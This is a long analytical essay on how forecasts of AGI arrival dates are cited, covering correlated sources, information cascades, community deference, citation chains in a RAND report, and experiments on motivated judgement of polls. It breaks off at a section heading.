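The Metaculus date for strong AGI moved more than two years later during 2025, which gave sceptics a new argument. The best-documented use of that argument is in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) by Wiblin, who is on the other side of the debate. The two sceptical forum posts appeared too early to mention the shift. No clear example of a critic quoting it has been found, so it isn't possible to check whether such critics acknowledged that the date moved earlier again in 2026.

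Critics may have had little use for the Metaculus forecast. Even after it moved later, its median date for AGI was November 2033, less than eight years away in January 2026. A critic who tells readers that AGI is fifty years off gains little by citing that date. Critics who have told readers to ignore Metaculus also can't easily start quoting it when its forecast moves in their favour.

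## When a community's own forecasts are counted as outside confirmation

Colbourn, the campaigner for a pause on AGI, defended his 10 percent headline by citing an aggregate of forecasts. This is a good defence if the forecasters formed their views independently of campaigners like him, but a much weaker one if they joined the same discussions and read the same reports, because the aggregate then partly reflects what the campaigners already believed.

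Circular confirmation means counting a forecast as independent support for a view when the forecasters already hold that view or relied on it. A writer can do this while quoting every available figure, so it is a different fault from selective citation.

Suppose that people who worry about AI expect AGI soon, and that some of them write the questions on a forecasting site, many forecast there, and most have read the same few reports. The site's median will then be close to their own date whether or not that date is right. Evidence supports a claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false, so the match between the community and the site is weak evidence for the date, though this doesn't show that the date is wrong.

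### What agreement between related sources is worth

Suppose *n* sources each estimate the date of AGI. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average estimate is then

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With independent sources it would be σ²/*n*. The related sources are therefore worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

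| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 sources | Worth of 20 sources | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of sources in a group have a correlation of 0.6, a sixth source from that group adds only 0.03 to the effective number of independent sources, while an equally good source with unrelated errors adds 1. Someone who already has five forecasts from one community should therefore look for the next one outside it.

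Related sources also look more reliable than they are, because they disagree less. Suppose the errors of the five sources each have a standard deviation of five years and a correlation of 0.6 with one another. Their dates will typically have a spread of only about 3.2 years. A reader who assumes the sources are independent will conclude that their average has a standard error of 3.2 / √5, or 1.4 years. The correct figure is 4.1 years, almost three times as large.

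The formula uses the correlation between forecasters' errors, not between their estimates. Two astronomers who predict the same eclipse agree perfectly, but that does no harm if both are right. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived and the forecasts' errors are unknown. The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration.

Counting the same source more than once has a similar effect on probabilities. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that AGI will arrive by a certain date, which is a probability of 20 percent, and then sees a forecast that AGI will arrive by then. If the forecast is three times as likely to appear when it is right as when it is wrong, the reader should multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If the reader meets the same forecast in a newspaper, a podcast and a policy report and multiplies by three each time, the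 odds become 27 to 4, or 87 percent. That would be correct for three independent forecasts, but the reader has seen only one, so the probability should stay at 43 percent.

Real sources often copy each other only in part. Suppose a source judging for itself says "yes" 75 percent of the time when AGI is going to arrive by the date, and 25 percent of the time when it isn't. A second source copies the first 60 percent of the time and otherwise judges for itself. If the first says yes, the second will also say yes 90 percent of the time if AGI is coming by the date and 70 percent of the time if it isn't. The second yes therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, which raises the reader's probability from 43 to 49 percent. If the sources were independent, it would have risen to 69 percent.

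A "no" from the other source would be much more informative because it can't be a copy. It would divide the odds by three and return the reader's estimate to 20 percent. Readers therefore have reason to discount agreement within a community, but not dissent.

### Information cascades

Copying can be sensible for each person and still leave the group badly informed. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants, A and B. What everyone knows slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have had a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The next person has a tip for B, but can infer the first person's tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so this person relies on what everyone knows and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from that choice, because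 the second would have picked A with either tip, and so faces the same decision. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 choose A.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named this an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their simplest model, everyone has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, sees what earlier people chose, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced. As soon as the choices lean far enough one way, everyone who follows ignores their own signal. The probability that a long line of people settles on the wrong choice is

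(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

If each person's signal is right 60 percent of the time, even a thousand people in line will go wrong as a group 37 percent of the time, barely better than the 40 percent for one person alone. If 101 people with equally accurate signals voted in secret, the majority would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

Metaculus fits this model imperfectly. People can see the current median on the strong AGI question before they forecast, much as diners can see which restaurant others chose. But a diner can only choose A or B, while a forecaster can add some private information by moving a date a few months. Forecasters can also change their minds later. A complete cascade is therefore unlikely, and partial copying is more plausible.

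Articles and reports are closer to the restaurant example. A writer either repeats a date or leaves it out, and readers seldom learn whether the writer had any other reason to believe it. The 1992 model also implies that a modest piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because the cascade rests on a few early signals. Large swings in a group's opinion therefore do not prove that its members think independently.

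### Whom forum users defer to

In October 2022 a survey asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning whose estimates they adopted instead of forming their own. The organisers advertised the survey in a forum post, and anyone could answer. Each of the 91 respondents ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most.

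Respondents most often named themselves, meaning they relied on their own view, and Ajeya Cotra, who had built an influential model of AI timelines at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each with roughly twice as many mentions as any answer below them. Metaculus was in the group below, although the organisers thought it didn't quite fit there. The results were similar when the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

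Some of the leading names rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so the organisers also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model as one cluster. By the formula above, someone who defers to all three people may be drawing on little more than one independent opinion.

When surveyed in 2022, these forum users said they relied mainly on themselves and a few well-known writers, and Metaculus ranked low. This counts against the simplest form of circular confirmation, in which a community takes its dates from a website and then cites the website in support. But respondents weren't asked where Metaculus forecasters get their dates. If those forecasters read the same writers, the forum's views and the website's median would share a source even though few forum users defer to Metaculus.

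The survey probably understates deference. People with their own views may have been keener to answer, and a commenter suggested that it is "cool" on these forums to claim an independent view. Another user doubted their own answer, writing that what they had been eager to call an independent view was partly confusion and partly beliefs picked up from the people around them. Respondents who named a lesser-known person may also have deferred to Cotra indirectly, if that person did. The answers predate ChatGPT, and the organisers warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative and that the line between deferring and thinking for oneself is vague.

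### Who makes the forecasts

We found no data on the jobs, affiliations or reading of the people who forecast on Metaculus's AI questions. Metaculus describes its community in general as "often inspired by altruistic causes" and mentions its many partnerships with nonprofits, universities and companies. That description would fit a site full of effective altruists, but it would also fit many others.

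Metaculus as an organisation has clearer ties to the community. Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. By August 2022 Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Karnofsky worked, and more than $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. These ties make it likely that people from the community hear about the site and use it, but they are not evidence that a funder or founder influenced anyone's forecast.

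The XPT collected data on affiliation. Its experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did, and they also expected AGI sooner and saw more danger in it. But the two groups also differed in their knowledge of AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap in their forecasts comes from belonging to a community.

Writers sometimes make the Metaculus crowd sound more like an outside authority than it is. One article listed Metaculus forecasts among expert predictions. When a reader objected, the author agreed that this was wrong, since most of the forecasters aren't experts in the field, and promised a correction. The author still wanted to keep the forecasts because of the site's track record, which is a better reason to include them.

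#### Samotsvety

Much more is known about Samotsvety, the small team whose forecasts often appear beside those of Metaculus. Eli Lifland, a co-founder who was later a member of the AI Futures Project, published forecasts by eleven members in Samotsvety (2022). Six had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Lifland gave separate figures for the five who had not, to reduce concern about bias towards the group's own views.

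| Event | All eleven | The five | Lowest and highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before AI is capable of it | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

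The five thought AGI somewhat less likely within 20 years than the whole team did, and slightly more likely by 2100. They differed more on danger, with estimates a little over half the whole team's. The team's figures include the five, so the gap between them and the other six is probably wider. One would expect this pattern if membership of the community affected views about danger more than views about timing.

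But five people are too few to establish that. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, and if he did the same for these five, each of their averages comes from only three forecasts. The five weren't complete outsiders either. One had already shared the movement's outlook, and several became more involved after joining.

Most of Samotsvety's members had also read, or at least skimmed, Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the team discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland then ranked the sources he would defer to on risk from AI, with people like Cotra and Carlsmith first and Samotsvety's aggregate second. A reader who followed this ranking and counted both sources would partly be counting Carlsmith's arguments twice.

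The team's next forecast shows how one opinion can appear in several places. While preparing a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI asked Samotsvety for an update. Samotsvety (2023) gave eight members' forecasts, using a definition of AGI adapted from a Metaculus question. Their dates for an even chance of AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. Epoch AI then rated the result the best of the judgement-based forecasts in its review. It is reasonable to ask a good team for a forecast and rate it highly, but anyone who cites both Samotsvety and the review's judgement-based forecasts as support for an early date counts the same eight people's forecasts twice.

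Samotsvety and *AI 2027* also overlap, because Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's discussions and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Readers can allow for this connection when it is mentioned, as it is in 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, but not when an article simply lists the two.

Samotsvety warned in its 2023 update that members who find AI important may have been the ones who chose to take part, and the team discussed whether it was mainly hearing arguments from one side.

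### A chain of citations in a RAND report

One of the main findings of RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting depends on its sources being independent. In the summary, Sarma and colleagues write that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these approaches independent and argue that the agreement between them "strengthens the signal". Later they rate the shift as a highly robust signal, explaining that the rating reflects consistency and independence, not accuracy.

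They cite three sources as evidence for the shift: the researcher survey by Grace and colleagues, Metaculus, and Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours. But Todd's review takes much of its evidence from the same survey and from Metaculus, so the three citations contain only two main series of dates. The review adds other evidence, including Samotsvety's move towards earlier dates and recent statements by the heads of AI companies. Todd also says that every group shortened its estimates, but he has only one reading for the XPT superforecasters, from 2022, which can't show a change.

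Sarma and colleagues cite the review again for their claim that "other prediction markets" show trends similar to those on Metaculus. The review covers no other forecasting platform or market, so it doesn't support the claim. This may be a drafting error. Language models wrote most of the report's text, and its human authors say they found and corrected wrong citations in the drafts.

The models based on computing power also have ties to the community. The best known is by Cotra, whom forum users named most often when asked about deference. Anyone on Metaculus who had read Cotra's report could carry its conclusions into the community prediction. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback, but they also thank Arvind Narayanan, a critic of such forecasts, so they consulted more than one camp.

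Another sentence cites an "independent" European assessment that reviewed "the same evidence" and found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too. The European team may have judged the evidence for itself, which has some value, but its assessment is not new evidence.

Sarma and colleagues recognise the general problem in a later chapter, where they warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also note that the firms that spend most on AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their forecasts and spending "reinforce each other rather than serve as independent confirmation". The summary, which may be all that a busy official reads, mentions only that all the methods have significant limitations.

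The survey, the website and the mathematical model are independent in the sense that they use different procedures, so a flaw in one needn't affect the others. The finding that dates have moved earlier holds even without the other two sources, because the researcher survey alone shows a move of 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The high rating for independence is harder to defend, because the people behind the three sources may have relied on the same information.

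Sceptics can make the same mistake by citing the superforecasters in the XPT and those on the LEAP panel as two separate groups that doubt early AGI. One research institute recruited both groups from the same small community, and some people may have taken part in both. An investor who cites both AI companies' spending and their leaders' predicted dates for AGI is also counting much the same belief twice.

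### Reasons to give the agreement more weight

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, including a sceptic who thinks the community prediction is absurd and wants to enter 2100. But 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who do forecast AGI there are unusually interested in AI. The site also gives more weight to recent forecasts, so somebody who enters 2100 once and never returns soon has almost no influence, while enthusiasts who update every month keep theirs.

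Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. If he was right, shared exposure to the same arguments is a smaller problem there than on his own team. But he meant this as a criticism, because people who forecast quickly on many questions have little to base their forecasts on, and it is easiest for them to stay near the forecast already displayed.

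The scoring rules should discourage copying the crowd, since a forecaster who does so earns little from the Peer score, while one who correctly departs from the crowd earns a lot. That reasoning holds for questions that resolve within months. On AGI questions, the reward is small and distant, so a forecaster who expects the crowd to be wrong has little to gain by departing from it.

Evidence from outside the community is a stronger reply. Grace's group, AI Impacts, wrote the survey questions and has ties to people who worry about AI, but it chose the respondents because they had published at leading AI venues. Probably few of these researchers took their dates from an internet forum, and their forecasts also moved earlier after 2022.

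These researchers may still share an error even if they have never met. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so experts as a group probably expect human-level AI too early, perhaps by decades. Surveying more of them doesn't remove this bias. But a constant bias cancels out when one survey is compared with the next, so it can't easily explain a shift of 13 years.

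The outside evidence supports the shift toward earlier dates better than it supports any particular date, because the median forecasts of the researchers and of LEAP's experts are still more than fifteen years later than Metaculus's. A campaigner can fairly say that people outside the community have also moved their dates earlier, but can't cite their forecasts as confirmation of AGI by 2030.

Even the direction of the trend in forecasts depends on the starting year. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median of 2040 for machines that could do most human jobs. The AI Impacts surveys had medians of 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The populations and definitions differ, but the medians seem to have moved later and then earlier rather than steadily earlier.

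The strongest reply is that informed people may agree because they are right. Someone who studies AI closely and concludes that AGI is near has a good reason to join a community that prepares for it, and in that case membership did not cause the view. Ignoring everyone with an interest in the subject would leave readers with people who know little about it, which was Todd's complaint about the XPT superforecasters. Shared errors can also be underestimates, which readers may not expect. When Todd compared forecasts of recent AI progress, he found that almost everyone had expected too little.

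Samotsvety's figures also show that people can read the same material and still disagree. Its members discussed the same report for weeks, yet their estimates of the chance of an AI takeover still ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. If they had just deferred to Carlsmith or to each other, their estimates would have been much closer together.

### Telling shared evidence from deference

Two forecasters may predict the same date because they studied the same facts or because one trusted the other. Their forecasts are correlated either way, but if both judged the facts, their agreement at least suggests that the facts support the date, and a reader can examine those facts. If one forecaster deferred to the other, only one person's judgement supports the date.

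One way to separate independent agreement from copying is to record what people believe before they see anyone else's answer. The XPT began this way, and months of discussion then changed the forecasts little. This is evidence that its superforecasters and experts didn't defer to each other during the tournament, but it doesn't show what participants had absorbed before it began. Metaculus could run a more direct test by hiding the community prediction from a random half of newcomers to an AGI question. If the half who saw it gave answers much closer to it, the difference would measure how much they copied.

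Timing can also help show whether forecasters are responding to evidence or deferring to someone they respect. When a new AI system does something surprising, people who respond to evidence should change their forecasts soon afterwards, even in groups that have no contact with each other. People who defer should change theirs after a respected person announces a new date without new evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward in April 2026, and the Metaculus median for strong AGI also moved earlier between mid-March and the middle of the year. This may suggest deference, but new AI systems also came out in those months, and the available readings of the median are too far apart to show which change came first. A daily record might show whether the median followed the announcement or the releases, provided they didn't fall in the same week.

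Researchers could also divide the evidence among forecasters. One group might see only data on the length of tasks AI can complete, and another only data on the revenue and costs of companies that use it. If both arrived at similar dates without knowing each other's answers, their agreement would be far stronger evidence than agreement between two groups that had read Cotra.

The correlation *r* can be estimated from short-term questions about AI, because forecasters' errors are known once those questions resolve. If members of a community tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions, their forecasts should count for less. The estimate would require many more resolved questions than the thirteen about AI behind the Metaculus scores that Vasco Grilo quoted in 2023. Errors about next year's AI systems also may not be related in the same way as errors about AGI.

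It is easy to ask forecasters how much they defer to others, but they may not know. One forum user, who saw an even chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, tried to publish figures close to their own view to avoid recirculating other people's opinions. They said it was hard to separate the two because their own view came from talking to a wide range of people.

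## What experiments and citation studies show about favouring welcome numbers

ARK Invest's chart and PauseAI's timelines page show that people cite forecasts selectively, but a handful of cases can't show how common this is or why it happens. No published study appears to have examined either question for forecasts about AI. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged opinion polls whose results they liked or disliked, and from studies that traced the citations behind a scientific claim.

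### Judging a poll by its result

In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, Madson and Hillygus (2019) asked 600 American adults in April 2017 whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. Each person then saw what looked like a Gallup poll on the question. One version had 61 percent of the public in favour and 34 percent against, another had the reverse, and a third was almost tied at 48 to 47. All three carried the same description of the poll's methods. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and informative the poll was.

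When the poll showed a clear majority, people on the winning side rated it two to three points higher on a thirteen-point scale than people on the losing side did. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.9 of a point on the five-point ratings behind that scale. When the poll was nearly tied, the two sides' ratings did not differ significantly.

The researchers had run a similar test in October 2016, with 1,448 people and a poll on the presidential election. When Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump by 51 to 42 percent, her supporters rated the poll about three points higher than his did. With a lead of 47 to 46, the two groups' ratings again did not differ significantly, so a general distrust of polls among Trump supporters can't easily explain the result. The researchers did not test a large Trump lead because they feared that participants would find it outlandish.

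*Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls* (Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,211 American adults judged the credibility of polls on gun control and abortion. The researchers varied the result, the channel that reported it (Fox News or MSNBC) and the amount of detail about methods. People found a poll less credible when the majority disagreed with them. Whether the channel shared their politics made no difference.

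In *If my candidate is behind, the poll must be biased*, Kuru, Traugott and Pasek (2016) describe another of their experiments, which more closely resembles choosing between two forecasts. They showed 299 people a news story about two equally good polls, one with Clinton six points ahead and one with Trump ahead by the same margin. Seventy percent correctly said that the polls were equally accurate, but almost everyone else preferred the poll that favoured their own party.

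The effect can also be much smaller. Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, analysed interviews from 1997 and 2000 in which about 2,100 people in Ohio heard about an imaginary poll on school vouchers, handguns or the state lottery. People rated a poll that agreed with them as more accurate by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.16 of a point on a five-point scale. That is at most about a quarter of the gap that Madson and Hillygus found. A state lottery probably stirs people less than immigration does, and the Ohioans only heard the poll described over the telephone. They were also roughly ten percentage points more likely to say that officials should consider a poll they agreed with.

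### Whether knowing about methods helps

In the experiment on gun control and abortion, people who knew more about politics were more biased in judging polls. Madson and Hillygus found no such pattern, but their participants knew so much about politics that there was little variation to study.

Information about methods did help in some cases. *Individuals Find Polls That Favor Their Candidates More Credible*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes a study in which researchers showed more than 900 people two election polls that could differ in quality. More educated participants were better at recognising the good polls, and less educated ones showed less bias when the polls differed in quality.

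Kuru and colleagues had another 320 people compare a good poll with a poor one, and quoted an expert commentator who explained which was better. Partisans accepted the explanation when the good poll favoured their candidate, but rated the two polls as equally accurate on average when it favoured the opponent.

The Ohio interviews suggest why expertise can fail to correct the bias. Only college graduates considered the poll's quality, and they did so most when they disagreed with the result and heard it before the methods. Someone who checks the methods only when a result is unwelcome will find more faults in unwelcome polls than in welcome ones, even if every fault is real.

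People who argue about AI timelines can choose from many real faults in crowd forecasts. For example, the XPT superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and Metaculus forecasters stake no money. Someone who raises only one of these objections can be accurate and still hold the two sources to different standards.

Disclosure may also help less with forecasts of AGI than with polls. Pollsters broadly agree that a large random sample is better than a self-selected one, and they can check their final polls against election results. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. A reader who learns exactly how a panel worked still can't tell how accurate such panels are.

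### Bias or reasonable doubt

A reader can trust a welcome forecast more than an unwelcome one without being biased. Suppose two readers each think a new forecasting panel has an even chance of being good. A good panel gives an early date 90 percent of the time if AGI is near and 10 percent of the time if it is far away. A bad panel gives an early date half the time in either case.

The panel then announces an early date. A reader who thought there was an 80 percent chance that AGI was near should now put the probability that the panel is good at 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 percent. A reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance should lower that probability to 34 percent. The two readers disagree about the panel because they started with different beliefs about AGI, not because of wishful thinking.

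This problem also affects the poll experiments. Someone can support a policy without expecting most people to agree, but *Calling Gevald*, a series of experiments on election forecasts, notes that people tend to assume others will choose as they do. A contrary poll therefore surprises them, which gives them a reason to doubt its source. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* warns that such dismissals are never enough to prove partisan bias, since most experimenters did not vary people's motives at random. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) also notes that rational and motivated learning often look alike.

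Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated them. Participants first gave a median guess for a number on a political subject such as crime or climate change, meaning they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower. A source then told them that it was higher or lower than their guess. Since participants considered both messages equally likely, neither gave a rational person any reason to trust the source more or less. Participants still tended to trust messages that suited their politics. This is better evidence of bias than the poll experiments, although it doesn't show how much of the effect in those experiments was due to bias.

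### From polls to forecasts of AGI

A poll records what people think now, while a forecast predicts what will happen. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist quoted by Undark (2026), finds it odd to compare "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device". A poll showing that most people oppose a policy doesn't mean the policy is bad, but a forecast that AGI will arrive late contradicts the view of someone who expects it soon. Distrust of unwelcome AGI forecasts could therefore be reasonable doubt, rather than bias, more often than distrust of unwelcome polls.

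An election soon shows how accurate the final polls were, but a forecast for 2050 may go unchecked for decades, so people who favour a convenient date have less reason to fear embarrassment. They might be more careful if they had money at stake and the deadline were near, but writers who quote an AGI date usually stake nothing on it.

Traugott (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don’t Necessarily Depend on Data Quality*, reports that researchers have reproduced the poll findings in Mexico and England, but suggests that the bias might be weaker or absent outside politics. Most people have no long-standing loyalty to an early or late date for AGI, but the campaigners, investors and critics who quote forecasts most often may feel much more strongly about the date.

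A forecast about AI can also be welcome without being pleasant, since a campaigner who dreads AGI can still find an early date useful. Similarly, parties in Israeli election campaigns sometimes warn their own supporters that the party is about to lose. *Calling Gevald*, named after this practice, reports experiments on when people voice such gloomy predictions to persuade others. The poll experiments measured what people believed, so they provide little evidence about which figure someone would quote to win an argument.

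The closest experiment on AI tested arguments instead of forecasts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. A similar study could give participants forecasts to read and compare the reactions of those who expect AGI early with those who expect it late.

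### How citations made a claim look established

The poll experiments test individual readers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the Harvard neurologist Steven Greenberg studied what can happen when hundreds of authors decide what to cite. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis.

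Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the claim. He recorded which papers each one cited, whether the citation supported or criticised the claim, and whether the paper had data of its own. A colleague checked his work on 17 percent of the papers. Greenberg then drew a map with papers as points and their 675 citations as arrows. Using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages, he identified the ten papers with the most authority, and all ten supported the claim.

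He identified three kinds of distortion. One, *citation bias*, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers from one laboratory had data supporting the claim, and six papers had data that weakened or refuted it. In three of the six, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres. Yet the four supporting papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the critical papers received about two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supporting ones, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the difference.

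*Amplification* means that a belief spreads through citations of papers that have no data on it. A reader who follows a reference may find only a review article that cites another review. Greenberg counted every such chain of citations and found that 95 percent passed through four reviews by one research group. There were 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones. Part of that contrast comes from the method, because one new citation can lengthen thousands of existing chains. The count of single citations was still very lopsided, with 636 supportive and 21 critical.

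*Invention* means presenting a claim as fact by citing something that doesn't establish it. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the statement that they do come first. Other papers cited work that did not address the point. Three reviews cited a paper as confirmation even though it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

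Greenberg also tested how much the neglect of contrary data mattered. He altered the map on a computer so that every supportive statement also cited the equivalent critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. This doesn't show that the claim was false, which he did not investigate, or that anyone hid evidence. No review article mentioned the critical findings, so many authors may never have heard of them.

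All three distortions have counterparts in the debate about AI. PauseAI left out the later dates. Sarma and colleagues counted Todd's largely second-hand evidence as a further source, which resembles amplification. The climate report changed the meaning of the Metaculus question it cited. These are single examples, whereas Greenberg could count every citation in a literature.

#### Numbers that spread without evidence

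*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) later applied Greenberg's method to two widely quoted claims, that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. The researchers collected 3,693 documents linked to these claims. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited as support had original data. At least six documents cited a United Nations report for the 40 percent figure, but the report does not contain it. The researchers calculated from the available data that the true shares could be anywhere from 18 to 50 percent for crops and from 45 to 90 percent for water.

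Some authors had turned a range such as "40–45%" into a plain 40 percent, which resembles quoting the median date for AGI without its quartiles. In about 9 percent of citation chains, an uncertain statement became a definite one, but the reverse happened in about 8 percent. Much of the distortion therefore looks like carelessness, and people can repeat a poorly supported number for decades without belonging to a camp that benefits from it.

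### Counting how each camp cites forecasts

Researchers could measure how common selective citation is in the AI debate by collecting dated statements about AGI and matching each one to every comparable forecast available that day. They would have to choose each camp's authors and publications before reading the statements. They should then draw texts at random, including those that quote no forecast, because a collection built from complaints on social media would mostly show who attracts complaints, rather than how common the practice is.

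Studies of other subjects could guide a study of AI forecasts. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* compared citations of prominent climate scientists and contrarians, using about 50,000 other climate scientists as an outside comparison. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that election forecasts were more prominent in media with left-leaning audiences. That difference alone doesn't show that those outlets chose forecasts that pleased their audiences, so a study of AI would also need to record which forecasts were available and what numbers they gave.

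A source's citation count depends partly on how many later papers could have cited it. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a network study about childhood asthma, the most cited article had 26 citations, from 76 percent of the papers that could have cited it. A newer article had only 11, but from 92 percent of the papers that could have cited it. A study of AI forecasts would also have to account for how recently each figure was published.

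For each statement, coders who don't know the author's name would record the definition of AGI, the figure quoted and any contrary figure mentioned. They could then rank the comparable dates from earliest to latest. If there are *m* dates and the quoted one is in place *R*, its score is

*u* = (*R* − ½) / *m*.

With eight dates, the earliest scores 0.06 and the latest 0.94. Random choices would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Researchers would need about 130 independent statements from each of two camps to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between them at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need more if a few authors supplied many of the statements.

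The researchers should compare the camps with each other, because an average other than 0.5 could have an innocent cause. Metaculus is free, easy to find and frequently updated, so everyone may quote it more often than a survey. If campaigners and sceptics quote it equally often, convenience explains the choice better than the date it forecasts. The researchers should also count how often each camp discloses a figure that goes against its view.

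Researchers could also test for selective citation by comparing who quotes a forecast before and after it changes. In 2025 the Metaculus median date for strong AGI moved later, and in 2026 it moved earlier. An author who trusts the site should quote it about as often after either change. If campaigners stopped quoting it in 2025 and resumed in 2026, while sceptics did the opposite, convenience would explain the pattern better than trust. Researchers would still have to allow for the possibility that any writer may be more likely to report a large change.

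Even this study could not show what authors were thinking, so an experiment should accompany it. Participants would first give their own date for AGI and say whether they want stricter regulation. They would then judge a panel whose methods are always the same but whose median is randomly set to 2030 or 2055. The most informative participants would expect AGI soon but oppose regulation. If they trust the panel more when its median is 2030, their beliefs about AGI are probably swaying them; if they trust it more at 2055, it is probably their policy preference. Afterwards, the researchers could give everyone the same eight forecasts and ask for a short article on AI policy, to see which figures people quote.

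## What the track records show, and how they are quoted

A writer has good reason to always quote the same group of forecasters if that group has been more accurate than the others. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, so accuracy has to be judged on shorter-term questions, such as how well AI would do on a mathematics test by a certain year. On these questions, people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than people who expected slow progress. It is less clear how much that record should count for their AGI dates.

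### Why short-term accuracy may not carry over

Some forecasting habits that help with short-term questions do harm over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think. This works well for the next few months but may be a bad rule for the next few decades, and forecasters who have absorbed it may not know where their intuition comes from.

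The essay also warns that predicting "no change" scores well until something changes. In its example, a catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2 percent chance each year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says 0.1 percent. The first is exactly right, but the second scores better in every year without a catastrophe and has an even chance of still being ahead after 34 years.

Forecasters who agree about next year's AI systems can also disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. One of their main disagreements is about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, which they can't resolve by looking at the scores.

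The date of AGI may also depend on politics, which technical forecasters have predicted less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected far more AI propaganda than there was, and wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological worlds.

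A short-term record still has some value. In the 2022 post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the forum user Jotto concedes that everyone may turn out to be guessing on thirty-year questions, but argues that anyone who does better than guessing is more likely to have done well on three-year questions than badly.

### Metaculus and the XPT

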